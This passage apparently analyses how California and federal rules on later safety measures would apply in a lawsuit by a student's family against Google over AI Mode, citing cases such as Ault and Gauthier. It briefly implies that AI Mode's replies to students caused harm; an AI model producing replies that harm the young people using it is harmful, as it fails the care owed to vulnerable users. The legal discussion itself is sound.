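California's Evidence Code excludes evidence of later safety measures only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle blamed its aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because strict liability does not depend on negligence. It also doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a fix out of one trial. The court extended the rule to strict liability claims about warnings in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984).

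The federal rule covers defects and warnings as well as negligence, and a federal court applies it even when state law governs the claims. Google can also limit the exception for feasibility. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a snow thrower case, the Ninth Circuit found that a manufacturer who argued that a safer design was not worth its drawbacks had not disputed feasibility. Google could therefore concede that a switch for AI Mode was possible and defend its reasons for not offering one. That concession would be hard to reconcile with its public statements that Search and AI cannot be separated.

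Removal may have deprived the family of useful evidence, but only if their strict liability claims survive. If the judge applies North Carolina law, which does not recognize those claims, the family would have only a negligence claim, and both courts would exclude the changes as proof of negligence.

The federal rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so Emma's lawyers could show jurors any safeguards that Google had built into the Gemini app by January 2026, when Common Sense Media found that the app ended conversations it classified as unsafe. The rule also does not cover a company's investigation of what went wrong, as the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989). If Google reviewed AI Mode's replies to students before it wrote the November plan, jurors could see the review even if the court excluded the plan.
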